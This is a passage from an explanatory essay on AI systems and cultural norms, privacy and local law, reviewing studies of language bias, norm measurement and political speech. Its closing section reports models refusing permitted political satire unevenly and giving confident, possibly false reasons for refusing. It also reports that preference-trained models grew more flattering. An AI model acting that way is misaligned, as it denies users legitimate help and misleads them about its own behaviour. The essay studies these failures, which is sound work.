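Part of the difference between languages comes from who controls what people publish in them. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts, along with news from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for matching passages in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. About 1.64% of its Chinese documents matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites wouldn't remove most of this material.

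To test whether such text changes a model, the team trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on additional scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but less strongly.

Commercial models showed a pattern that fits this explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and in English, with all the answers translated into one language and unlabelled. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and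 88.2% for Claude Opus.

The team then tested the same four models on 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more likely the models were to answer more favourably about its government in its own language than in English. This is a correlation, and the companies don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to confirm the cause. The Llama experiment makes the explanation plausible, though it may not resemble how companies train much larger models. The commercial models tested are now obsolete, but *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that the findings held when the team reran the analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5. The team has no evidence that governments set out to influence the models.

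The study measured how favourably models describe governments, not what they advise daughters, but it still gives good reason not to assume that a model represents a community's views just because it answers in that community's language. Its training text may overrepresent the views of whoever controls the press. Someone who fled Turkmenistan and asks about its politics in Turkmen may get an answer that favours the government they fled.

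### When to use sensitive context

Leibo and colleagues list the context that a system could use to behave appropriately:

- **To use first, mostly public:** the user's region, the social roles of the user and the people they deal with, the day's news and weather, holidays, and the kind of app.
- **Sensitive:** age, gender, race, other social identities, and the type of place the user is in, such as a library or a casino.

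They treat the second group as sensitive because models that use such data can easily learn to discriminate, and because the data can identify people who would rather keep it private. Social roles arguably belong there too, since being a patient or a debtor can be as private as age.

Ignoring sensitive context can also lead to mistakes. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which automated systems and human moderators flagged posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. Automated filters also tend to rate drag queens' posts as toxic, because they don't detect when insults are playful. A moderator who knew more about the writers could avoid some of these mistakes. But a system would need to use that information only where it is relevant, and Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that models don't do this reliably.

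Leibo and colleagues recommend deciding when to use such data by *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. The theory defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which a person shared it, rather than as secrecy. Nissenbaum's later formulation describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Patients expect their doctor to pass test results to a specialist, for example, but not to their employer.

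Suppose the young woman told her assistant in March that she is Catholic, while asking for help with a christening reading. In June she asks about the job. If the assistant uses her religion in its answer, the information, sender and recipient are the same, but she shared it for a different purpose. She might welcome this or find it presumptuous. If her employer's staff assistant had access to the same memory, the recipient would also be different, and the violation would be clear.

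The test is harder to apply to AI systems than to doctors because people have had little time to form expectations about what an assistant should remember. Communities also disagree about privacy, so the system may need to identify which community's norms apply before it can determine whether it may use the information that would reveal this. A cautious approach is to rely on sensitive facts only when the user has brought them up for the task at hand, and otherwise to ask the user.

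### Guessing or asking

Whether a clarifying question is worth asking depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do. Take an example with invented numbers, in which adults in community A choose their own careers and parents in community B have a large say. A young woman asks for career advice, and the system thinks she belongs to A with probability 0.7 and otherwise to B. If it applies A's norms and she belongs to B, she may follow advice that ignores her parents' views and fall out with her family, a harm of 10. If it applies B's norms and she belongs to A, she has to read unnecessary advice about consulting her parents, a harm of 2. Asking her which norms apply takes time and may irritate her, a harm of 1.

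The expected loss of each option is its cost multiplied by the chance of incurring it:

- Applying A's norms: 0.3 × 10 = 3
- Applying B's norms: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4
- Asking: 1

So the system should ask. If it can't, it should apply B's norms, even though she probably belongs to A, because wrongly applying B's norms would be much less harmful than wrongly applying A's. The table shows how changing one number at a time can reverse the decision to ask.

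| Change | Apply A's norms | Apply B's norms | Ask | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | Ask |
| Probability of A rises to 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Apply A's norms |
| Probability of A falls to 0.4 | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | Apply B's norms |
| Asking costs 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 | Apply B's norms |
| Applying A's norms to a member of B costs 3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 | Apply A's norms |
| Applying B's norms to a member of A costs 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | Apply B's norms |

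With the original loss values, asking is best when the probability of A is between 0.5 and 0.9, assuming she answers. If the system falls back on B's norms when users ignore the question, asking stops being worthwhile once more than about 29% of users ignore it. But if the system can remember her answer, one question may prevent many later mistakes, though storing the answer somewhat reduces her privacy.

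A serious weakness of the calculation is that it adds up harm across different people. At a probability of 0.95, the system applies A's norms to everyone, and the one user in twenty who belongs to B suffers the entire harm of 10. The average harm is low, but it falls on the same minority every time. The values assigned to these harms are also open to dispute. A daughter who wants to break with her community's expectations might not consider advice based on A's norms a mistake.

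Sometimes the system can state its assumptions instead of guessing or asking. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model either request the missing location or state the scope of its answer, and the same works for norms. The assistant could say that its advice assumes her parents don't depend on her, and add what would change if they do. This is harder when the assistant has to act, since it can't send two versions of a letter.

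If the system asks the user a question, it should ask for the fact that would change its answer. "Would your parents struggle without you?" is more useful and less intrusive than "What is your religion?"

### Signs that the system has misread the context

Stereotyped answers are the easiest failure to recognise. In an example from OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a user asked for a restaurant in San Francisco. The model suggested upscale American food when the user's name was Anne and Asian fusion when it was Quynh. Nothing in the request made the name relevant. Developers can test for stereotyping by changing only the name and comparing the answers, though a single pair proves little because answers also vary by chance.

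Answers that change with language alone are harder to judge, because some differences in tone are reasonable. A fair test states the same facts in both languages, for example that the young woman lives in Toronto and her parents live in Kerala, and checks whether the substance of the advice still differs. Developers can't assume that any remaining difference reflects the speakers' culture, since *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments shifted between languages in ways that only partly matched established cultural patterns. Spelling out the setting may help. Powdthavee's *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found that explicit cues about institutions can suppress differences between languages.

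The system doesn't need to ask a question if every likely answer would lead to the same reply. To proofread a resignation letter, for example, it doesn't need to ask where the user's parents live. Questions about background would also burden some users more than others. A person whose name, language and location all suggest the same country would seldom have to explain herself, while a migrant might have to explain herself every time she opened the app.

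## Finding out what a community's norms are and who speaks for it

Suppose the young woman has told the assistant that her family is from Kerala, in southern India, and that she cares what people there will think of her. The assistant then needs information on how they regard a daughter who moves away for work. Developers have five main sources of evidence on such questions.

| Source | What it measures | Whom it tends to miss | Main cost |
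| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model | What the training text suggests about a community | People who publish little | Almost none |
| Opinion surveys | What a sample of people say they think | Groups with no list of members, such as forums and diasporas | Sampling, translation and fieldwork |
| Ratings of AI answers | Which of the available answers people like | Anyone who wanted an answer that wasn't available | Raters' pay |
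| Organized deliberation | Which rules people accept after seeing other people's views | People without the time or interest to take part | Organizers' and participants' time |
| Records of what a community accepts or removes | What members and moderators let stand | Silent readers and former members | Little money, but often no consent |

### Asking the model

The cheapest method is to ask a model how people in a given society would judge something. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) checked such answers against a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. Respondents rated them from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).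 GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked to estimate the average rating of every scenario in every society.

Within a single society, the models did well. Their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match, so they could generally rank behaviours by how much people would mind them. They did badly on the differences between societies. The spread of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey, depending on the model. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scenario, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33, and no higher than 0.40 after the researchers corrected for noise in the data. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar pattern in broader cultural values, with the models' profiles of different countries clustered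 near the middle of almost every scale.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking. The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about conduct they find vulgar, so the training text may contain more about it. None of the 15 behaviours involved family duties, so it is hard to say how well the models would do on questions about a daughter's career.

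Asking the models in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the shortfall in variation shrank by 22% to 69%. But some of the extra variation didn't match the survey. When the team asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own language, the added differences matched the survey better for two models but not for the other two. No model recovered the differences between people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, who had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, in either English or Arabic.

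When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. But survey answers from at least three other societies were always closer to these ratings than Americans' answers were. The default ratings seem to reflect the models' estimates of American norms more than the norms themselves.

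Models are also poor at predicting how norms change. An earlier survey, from the start of the century, covered 26 of the societies. For these, three of the four models predicted the direction of change less accurately than someone who always guessed that people had become more permissive.

The survey is an imperfect measure because it relied on convenience samples. In the average society, 70% of respondents were students, so parents are missing from the answers to the job question. The researchers found that students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, but this is partly because students made up most of those samples.

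A single human informant may not be much better than a model. Depending on the model, between 46% and 82% of respondents in the average society gave ratings further from their own society's average than the model's estimates were. This comparison favours the models, because respondents gave their own views rather than estimating the average. Still, a developer who relies on one colleague from Kerala to describe the norms there takes a similar risk to one who relies on a model.

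### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Eriksson and colleagues asked models to predict other people's answers. More often, researchers give a model the survey as if it were a respondent and see which country's answers are closest to the model's. They first put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest possible answer and dividing by the range. Suppose people rate the statement "grown children should follow their parents' wishes about work" from 1 to 4. A national average of 3.1 becomes (3.1 − 1) / 3 = 0.70, and a model's answer of 2 becomes 0.33, so the gap is 0.37. Combining the gaps from many questions gives an overall distance between the model and each country.

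A model's survey answers can depend heavily on how the researcher formats the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning, but the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. Reversing the options could therefore make a model seem to move from one country's views to another's.

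Telling the models to answer as people from a particular country didn't solve the problem. With one published prompt, the average distance between models' answers and people's answers was about six times the average distance between the answers of people in different countries. A prompt optimized by software for the task reduced the ratio to about two. On average, a developer who needed to estimate how Nigerians would answer would have done better to use the answers of people in another country, such as Germany, than those of a model told to answer as a Nigerian.

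Khan and colleagues also revisited a result in which GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others. The original test forced the model to choose. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time.

These models are about two years old, and their instability doesn't account for the newer findings. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study with a more direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100, all four models still understated the differences between societies. But the models were estimating averages, so the result doesn't show that newer models have stable opinions of their own. Anyone who claims that a model "reflects Brazilian values" should at least check that it still does when the order of the options is reversed.

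Surveys of people have limits too, even with a representative sample. They usually record attitudes, but a norm also requires people to show approval or disapproval. A man in Kochi may tell an interviewer that daughters should choose their own jobs, and still gossip about a niece who did. Results on one subject are also a poor guide to others. Khan and colleagues found that grouping countries by one or two cultural dimensions barely predicted how they would group on all six, for people as well as models. A developer can't safely infer how families in Kerala treat a daughter's career from what Indians in general say about religion.

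### Ratings of AI answers

Developers can also show people several AI answers and ask which they prefer. This gives more relevant evidence, because people are judging how an AI behaves rather than how a neighbour does.

In an influential early effort, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023, and many of these conversations were about values or controversial subjects. Each participant earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, which came to roughly £16,000 in total. All of them spoke English, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated.

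The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One small Llama model fell seven places when only participants from Asia were counted, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those from Africa. The researchers also simulated letting 100 randomly chosen Americans pick one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, their choice tended to suit the population as a whole slightly better than the choice of a representative group, but it suited non-white participants worse. No model had majority support, since participants chose even the most popular one at most 45% of the time when they compared it with three others.

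Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. If all four answers tell the young woman that it is her life, raters cannot show that they would prefer one that starts with her parents. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that models' answers often lack this kind of variety. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, and people within every country disagreed widely. But when 21 models answered the same everyday requests in English, they almost always favoured secular values and self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

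On average, only 15% of a model's sets of four answers included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much they disagree. Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, far more than in PRISM, and few developers could afford to do this for every country, let alone every forum.

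Using a model to simulate raters would be much cheaper than recruiting people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries and had GPT-4o simulate each of them. The simulated raters ranked the tested models in roughly the same overall order as the real raters did, but they were much worse at matching individual judgments and resembled one another far more than real people do. A developer who relied on them would probably overlook dissenters first.

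The follow-up also showed a weakness in ratings by real people. Models that the team had trained on PRISM ratings flattered users more and did more to build a relationship with them, and participants preferred these models. Ratings therefore partly measure what pleases the rater. The young woman might like an answer that takes her side and still know that her aunts would think it improper for a stranger to give it.

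### Asking the public to write the rules

Ratings show what people choose but often not why. In organized deliberation, people propose rules and respond to one another's proposals. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe an early attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. They used public input to write a "constitution", a list of principles by which a model judges its own answers during training. (OpenAI has consulted the public on its own rules too, mainly with a view to its defaults.)

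In 2023, 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organizers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that this kind of training couldn't carry out, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. That left 275. Software then sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, and the organizers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*. This score multiplies together the estimated share of each group that agrees with a statement:

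GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that one group loves and the other rejects gets a low score. The organizers kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher.

About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

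The process shows that a developer can turn public input into a working model, but it involved little deliberation, because participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them. The organizers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI and consulted no one outside the United States. General principles also leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Almost everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful, even if they disagree about whether respect means deferring to the daughter or to her parents.

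### What a community accepts and removes

Most communities can't pay for a survey or run a consultation. But an online forum leaves a record of what its members posted, answered and voted up. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, use this record to train a model without asking anyone for ratings. Their method has five steps:

1. Software turns each past post and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
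2. For a new post, it finds the past posts most like it, 150 in the main tests.
3. It collects the replies to those posts and measures how densely they cluster around each candidate reply.
4. Of two candidates, it labels the one in the denser area as the community's preference.
5. The model trains on many such pairs, through the same procedure that developers use with human preferences.

The density around a candidate *x* is proportional to (1/*k*) Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ⱼ), where the *x*ⱼ are the *k* replies from step 3. The function *K* is close to 1 when two replies are nearly the same and falls towards 0 as they become more different. On a support forum, for example, most replies to a frightened newcomer might be gently encouraging. A brisk lecture would be very different from most of them, so the density around it would be low.

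Gerard and Volkova first tried the measure on seven Reddit forums where votes showed which of two replies people preferred. It identified the preferred reply 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% to 80% for a model trained on human preferences. It was usually more accurate where voters agreed more strongly, and less accurate when density was measured across a whole forum instead of among similar posts. What a forum accepts apparently depends on the situation, much as it does offline.

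They then trained a small model on four communities for which they had no such preference data. Three were eating disorder support communities on different platforms, and the fourth documented a conflict on the Russian-language network VK. Other language models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model's replies to those of an untrained version 72% to 81% of the time. They preferred its replies to those of a version trained only to imitate the community's posts just 54% to 58% of the time, though the paper's text gives a higher figure for one community than its table does. On a sample of 200 examples, the judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time. The method therefore helps, but most of the benefit comes from having the community's text.

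In the Reddit test, the pool of past replies included those that voters had liked less. The measure therefore captures what is typical, and reflects approval only to the extent that members usually post what others approve of.

Moderators' removals are fairly direct evidence of what a community disapproves of. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit forums over ten months. They trained a classifier on each forum's removals and compared which comments the classifiers would reject. Some norms held across most of Reddit, including those against personal attacks, misogynistic slurs and racist or homophobic abuse. Others held only among groups of similar forums, and some in a single forum. A familiar example of a local norm comes from r/AskHistorians, where moderators delete jokes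 and one-line answers that would be welcome in most other places on the site.

A developer that knows nothing about a forum might start with the widely shared norms, but "widely shared" here means shared by the moderators of large forums on one American platform, which also has its own rules. Removals are also evidence only of the norms that people break. If everyone in a forum knows never to mention a member's real name, the log of deleted comments may not reflect that rule at all.

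### A community split 60 to 40

All of these methods become harder to interpret when members disagree. Imagine a community of 100 people in which 60 think parents should have the last word on a grown daughter's job and 40 think she should. Different evidence gives very different pictures of it:

| Evidence | Share on the parents' side |
| --- | --- |
| A survey of all 100 members | 60% |
| Posts, if the 60 post twice as often as the 40 | 75% |
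| Posts, if half of the 40 have also left | 86% |
| Posts, if instead the 40 post three times as often as the 60 | 33% |

The last row shows that an active minority can look like the majority. Training may exaggerate the imbalance, because a model that learns to prefer the more common kind of reply may give it almost every time, even when the majority is only 60%. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that silent readers and former members leave no signal, although a model trained on the community may still affect them. Former members matter particularly because some may have left over the norm in question.

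A log of removals reflects moderators' views even more heavily. One moderator with strong views and a lot of free time can delete thousands of comments, and members may put up with this without agreeing. Common practice is also a poor guide to what people endorse. Everyone in an office may answer email at midnight without thinking it wrong for a colleague not to. To tell a norm from a habit, a developer has to look at what members criticise as well as what they do.

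A model can get a population's average opinion right while being wrong about the people within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows this with an invented example of two equal-sized groups, which is easy to adapt to this case. Suppose 80% of parents and 20% of daughters think parents should decide. A model that swaps the two groups' views still gets the overall 50% right, so a test that compares only national averages would give it a perfect score.

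When a community is split, its views still have to be turned into a rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule, but group-aware consensus protects a minority more than a simple vote does. Suppose a community is split into groups of 60 and 40 people, and the statement "tell daughters to follow their parents' wishes" has 90% support in the larger group and 15% in the smaller. It wins an ordinary vote with 60%, but its consensus score, which multiplies the two groups' levels of support, is only 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, far below the cut-off. "Ask whether her parents depend on her" might have 88% and 85% support, and its score of about 0.75 would get it into the constitution.

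The protection has gaps. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group affects the score only through its few votes. The score also falls as the number of groups grows. With five groups, a statement that 90% of each group supports scores only 0.59 and would fail the same cut-off. Where the groups disagree most, neither side's rule passes, so the model falls back on its existing behavior.

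The assistant can tell the young woman that her community is divided and that a majority would probably side with her parents. (Whether a model should also reproduce a population's full range of views is a separate design question.) The size of that majority may matter less to her than how its members would behave. Sixty people who would grumble and then come to her farewell party are easier to live with than ten who would stop speaking to her mother. Few surveys measure this, but she may know how the people around her would react.

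A forum bot that removes comments must either delete a given comment or leave it up, and a bare majority is weak support for deleting one that 40% of members consider acceptable.

### Who can speak for the members

People may obey someone who doesn't represent their views, so asking whoever is in charge, though simpler, may not reveal what a community's norms are. Spokespeople are most reliable on matters they decide themselves. Forum moderators know what they will remove, and a bishop can state Catholic doctrine, but neither can say with the same authority what most members privately think or how strictly they keep the rules at home.

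Many communities have no official spokesperson. A government can state its country's laws, but it has no special knowledge of the country's manners and may have reasons to describe them selectively. The head of a Keralite association in Toronto can speak for the association, but its members may well be more traditional than other Keralites in the city, because people who care less about the old customs have less reason to join.

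A developer that consults a spokesperson should also hear from ordinary members, especially those the norm burdens most. For a norm about daughters' careers, that means daughters, including some who moved away. Their views don't automatically outweigh everyone else's, and many may support the custom. But a description of the norm that comes only from people who benefit from it is likely to understate disagreement.

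Consent matters as well as accuracy. Gerard and Volkova argue that learning from existing posts spares people in eating disorder communities the distress that explicit rating tasks could cause, and avoids problems of consent. The second claim is doubtful, because people wrote those posts for others with the same illness, and most had no reason to expect that a model would learn to sound like them. By the standard of contextual integrity, the information has moved to a new recipient for a new purpose, even if the posts were public. Gerard and Volkova call for consultation before anyone deploys such a model in a sensitive community, and for ways to object and opt out where feasible. They also advise against using the method across a whole platform. A community should at least have a chance to dispute the norms a developer has inferred before the developer puts them into a product.

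## Complying with one country's law without applying it everywhere

Developers can usually identify a national law more easily than an informal norm. It is harder to limit the law's effects to the country that passed it. If a developer trains one global model to obey one country's law, the model may also follow that law for users everywhere else.

Thailand's criminal code, for example, punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison. Suppose a student in Bangkok and a Thai student in Brisbane both ask an assistant for a flyer criticizing him, each for a protest in her own city. For each request, the developer has to answer five questions:

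1. Does the law reach this provider, this user and this output?
2. Does the law conflict with international human rights standards?
3. What is the smallest territory in which the developer can comply?
4. What will the user be told?
5. Has the restriction leaked to users elsewhere?

### Whether the law reaches the exchange

The Bangkok request clearly falls under Thai law, since the user, the flyer and its readers are all in Thailand. Thailand's ability to enforce that law against the developer depends largely on whether the company has staff, customers or assets there. Even if it has none, the authorities may block the service.

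Thai courts can try people who insult the king from abroad, because the criminal code treats this as an offence against national security. In 2011 a Thai court jailed Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, for posting a translation of a banned royal biography while he lived in Colorado. Police arrested him after he returned to Thailand. The student in Brisbane could therefore face prosecution if she goes home, and the assistant should mention this. But Australia doesn't enforce Thailand's law on royal insults, so the developer has no legal reason to refuse her request.

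A law may also restrict only some speech about a subject. The Thai law forbids defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent. It doesn't forbid explaining how the succession works, so a model that avoids discussing the monarchy altogether is stricter than the law requires.

### Article 19 and Principle 23

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". States may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. A ban on publishing sexual images of people without their consent can pass this test, because it protects the rights of the people shown.

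The Thai law very probably fails this test. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the treaty as incompatible with laws that penalize criticism of authority and government. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) relies on this interpretation. The paper is by the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.

The treaty binds only states that have joined it. Thailand has, but China signed without ratifying, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have done neither. The treaty doesn't bind companies. For them, the main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Although not legally binding, the principles apply to companies wherever they operate.

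Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights everywhere. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as seriously as legal compliance. When the law conflicts with human rights, they should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights", which doesn't require breaking the law. According to the official commentary, they should respect human rights as far as the circumstances allow and be able to show what they did. A developer can make a reasonable case that it has done this if it refuses the flyer only in Thailand and explains why. It would have no such case if it trained its model to avoid criticizing the king anywhere, because nothing in Australia prevented it from helping the student in Brisbane.

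### Whether to defer or resist

A foreign company has a weak claim to overrule a country's legislature. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States does not, and each can defend its choice from its own history and constitution. Germans can vote out the politicians who keep the law, but not a Californian company's policy team. Defying a country's law can also seriously harm users there. If Thailand blocked the assistant for helping to make a few illegal flyers, a student in Bangkok would also lose its help with chemistry and medical questions.

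The democratic argument for deferring to a country's law depends on people being free to criticize that law and campaign against it. A ban on criticizing the ruler takes away some of that freedom, so it deserves less deference than a law that leaves its opponents free to speak. Compliance can also encourage other governments to make similar demands, particularly if the company gives in at the first informal request.

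Human rights standards don't always settle which laws deserve deference. In 1996 the Human Rights Committee accepted a French conviction for denying that the Nazis used gas chambers to kill Jews, but its 2011 guidance describes laws that punish opinions about historical facts as incompatible with the treaty. A developer could reasonably follow Germany's ban on Holocaust denial in Germany while complying with the Thai law only when it has to.

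A company has some options between obeying a government's demand and defying it. The Oversight Board points to the Global Network Initiative, through which technology companies, human rights groups and others have worked out when to resist such demands. A company can ask for a demand in writing, read it as narrowly as the wording permits, and challenge it in court. These steps at least make the government state what it wants and under which law.

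### Limiting the territory and telling the user

Courts have disagreed about how far online restrictions should extend. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that EU law doesn't require Google to remove search results worldwide when someone in Europe exercises the right to delisting. Google had to remove them from its versions for EU countries and discourage people there from getting around the restriction. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order in a trade secrets dispute that required Google to remove a company's websites from its results worldwide.

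When a law conflicts with human rights standards, compliance should usually cover the smallest possible territory. An AI developer can put the restriction in a layer that it can turn on for one country, such as a filter between the model and users in Thailand. Changing the shared model's training would affect everyone. The filter will sometimes get a user's location wrong because internet addresses can be misleading, but these errors would do much less harm than applying Thai law worldwide.

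The user should then learn why the answer is missing. The Board asks companies to identify the country and the restriction involved, even when a government has applied only informal pressure. If the student in Bangkok read that Thai law prevents the service from criticizing the king for users in Thailand, she would know that her request isn't immoral or against a worldwide company rule. The software that applied the restriction should produce this message, because the model's own explanation may be made up.

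### The Oversight Board's test for leaks

In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to find out whether restrictive laws affect answers elsewhere. It compared five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticizing authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

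For each jurisdiction there were four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution and the government in general. The researchers made seven requests about each target and repeated every request five times. They asked for:

- a protest flyer and a satirical limerick
- yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest
- an argument justifying violence against the target, and a limerick depicting or endorsing it

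The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian internet address to servers mostly in the United States, with the cloud companies' extra content filters turned off. Excluding technical failures, they received 13,524 answers. Software sorted these into refusals and non-refusals, and its results matched human reviewers' judgments on 97% of a test sample. An answer also counted as a refusal if it dodged the task, for instance by praising the person it was supposed to satirize.

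The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The figure for China was 45% (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). After adjusting for the model, jurisdiction and target, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for permissive ones (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). The interval is wide despite the large number of answers, partly because they concerned only ten jurisdictions.

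The averages hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for eight of them:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

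Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro behaved quite differently, even though they come from the same company. GPT-5.2 refused often but treated the two groups of jurisdictions alike. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, so a gap between the groups is avoidable, but both models also wrote about violence more readily than the others. When researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to justify violence against authorities, it did so in 46% of cases. Overall, the models refused more than 90% of requests involving violence for both groups.

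It is less clear that the laws themselves cause the gap. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% for Taiwan and 47.5% for the others. Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against President Erdoğan. Some models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems in their training text rather than to what the law forbids.

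The flyer request began "There is a protest in" and named the jurisdiction, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was in Bangkok and faced prison. The Australian internet address wouldn't correct that assumption unless the software passed it on to the model. The Board warns that people protesting in Brisbane against events in China or Saudi Arabia might get less help, but the researchers would have had to place the protest in Brisbane to test this directly. The limerick request is better evidence of a leak because it mentioned no protest, though the models refused limericks less often than flyers.

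The models gave many reasons for refusing. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law on insulting the king, and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned Saudi law and the safety of people linked to the flyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused flyers against Xi Jinping and Mohammed bin Salman all five times, sometimes citing a rule against criticizing any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Models can't reliably report the causes of their own behaviour, so these explanations don't show that a developer wrote a rule about Xi. Users are still given confident explanations that may be false.

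On the opinion questions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments, often citing democratic values. But they were also more likely to discourage protest against the restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers that found no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive governments, so discouraging protest didn't always imply sympathy for the government. Their answers on whether the governments had done a good job did not differ significantly between the groups. Models that rarely refused, such as Llama 4 Maverick, had a disproportionate effect on all these results.

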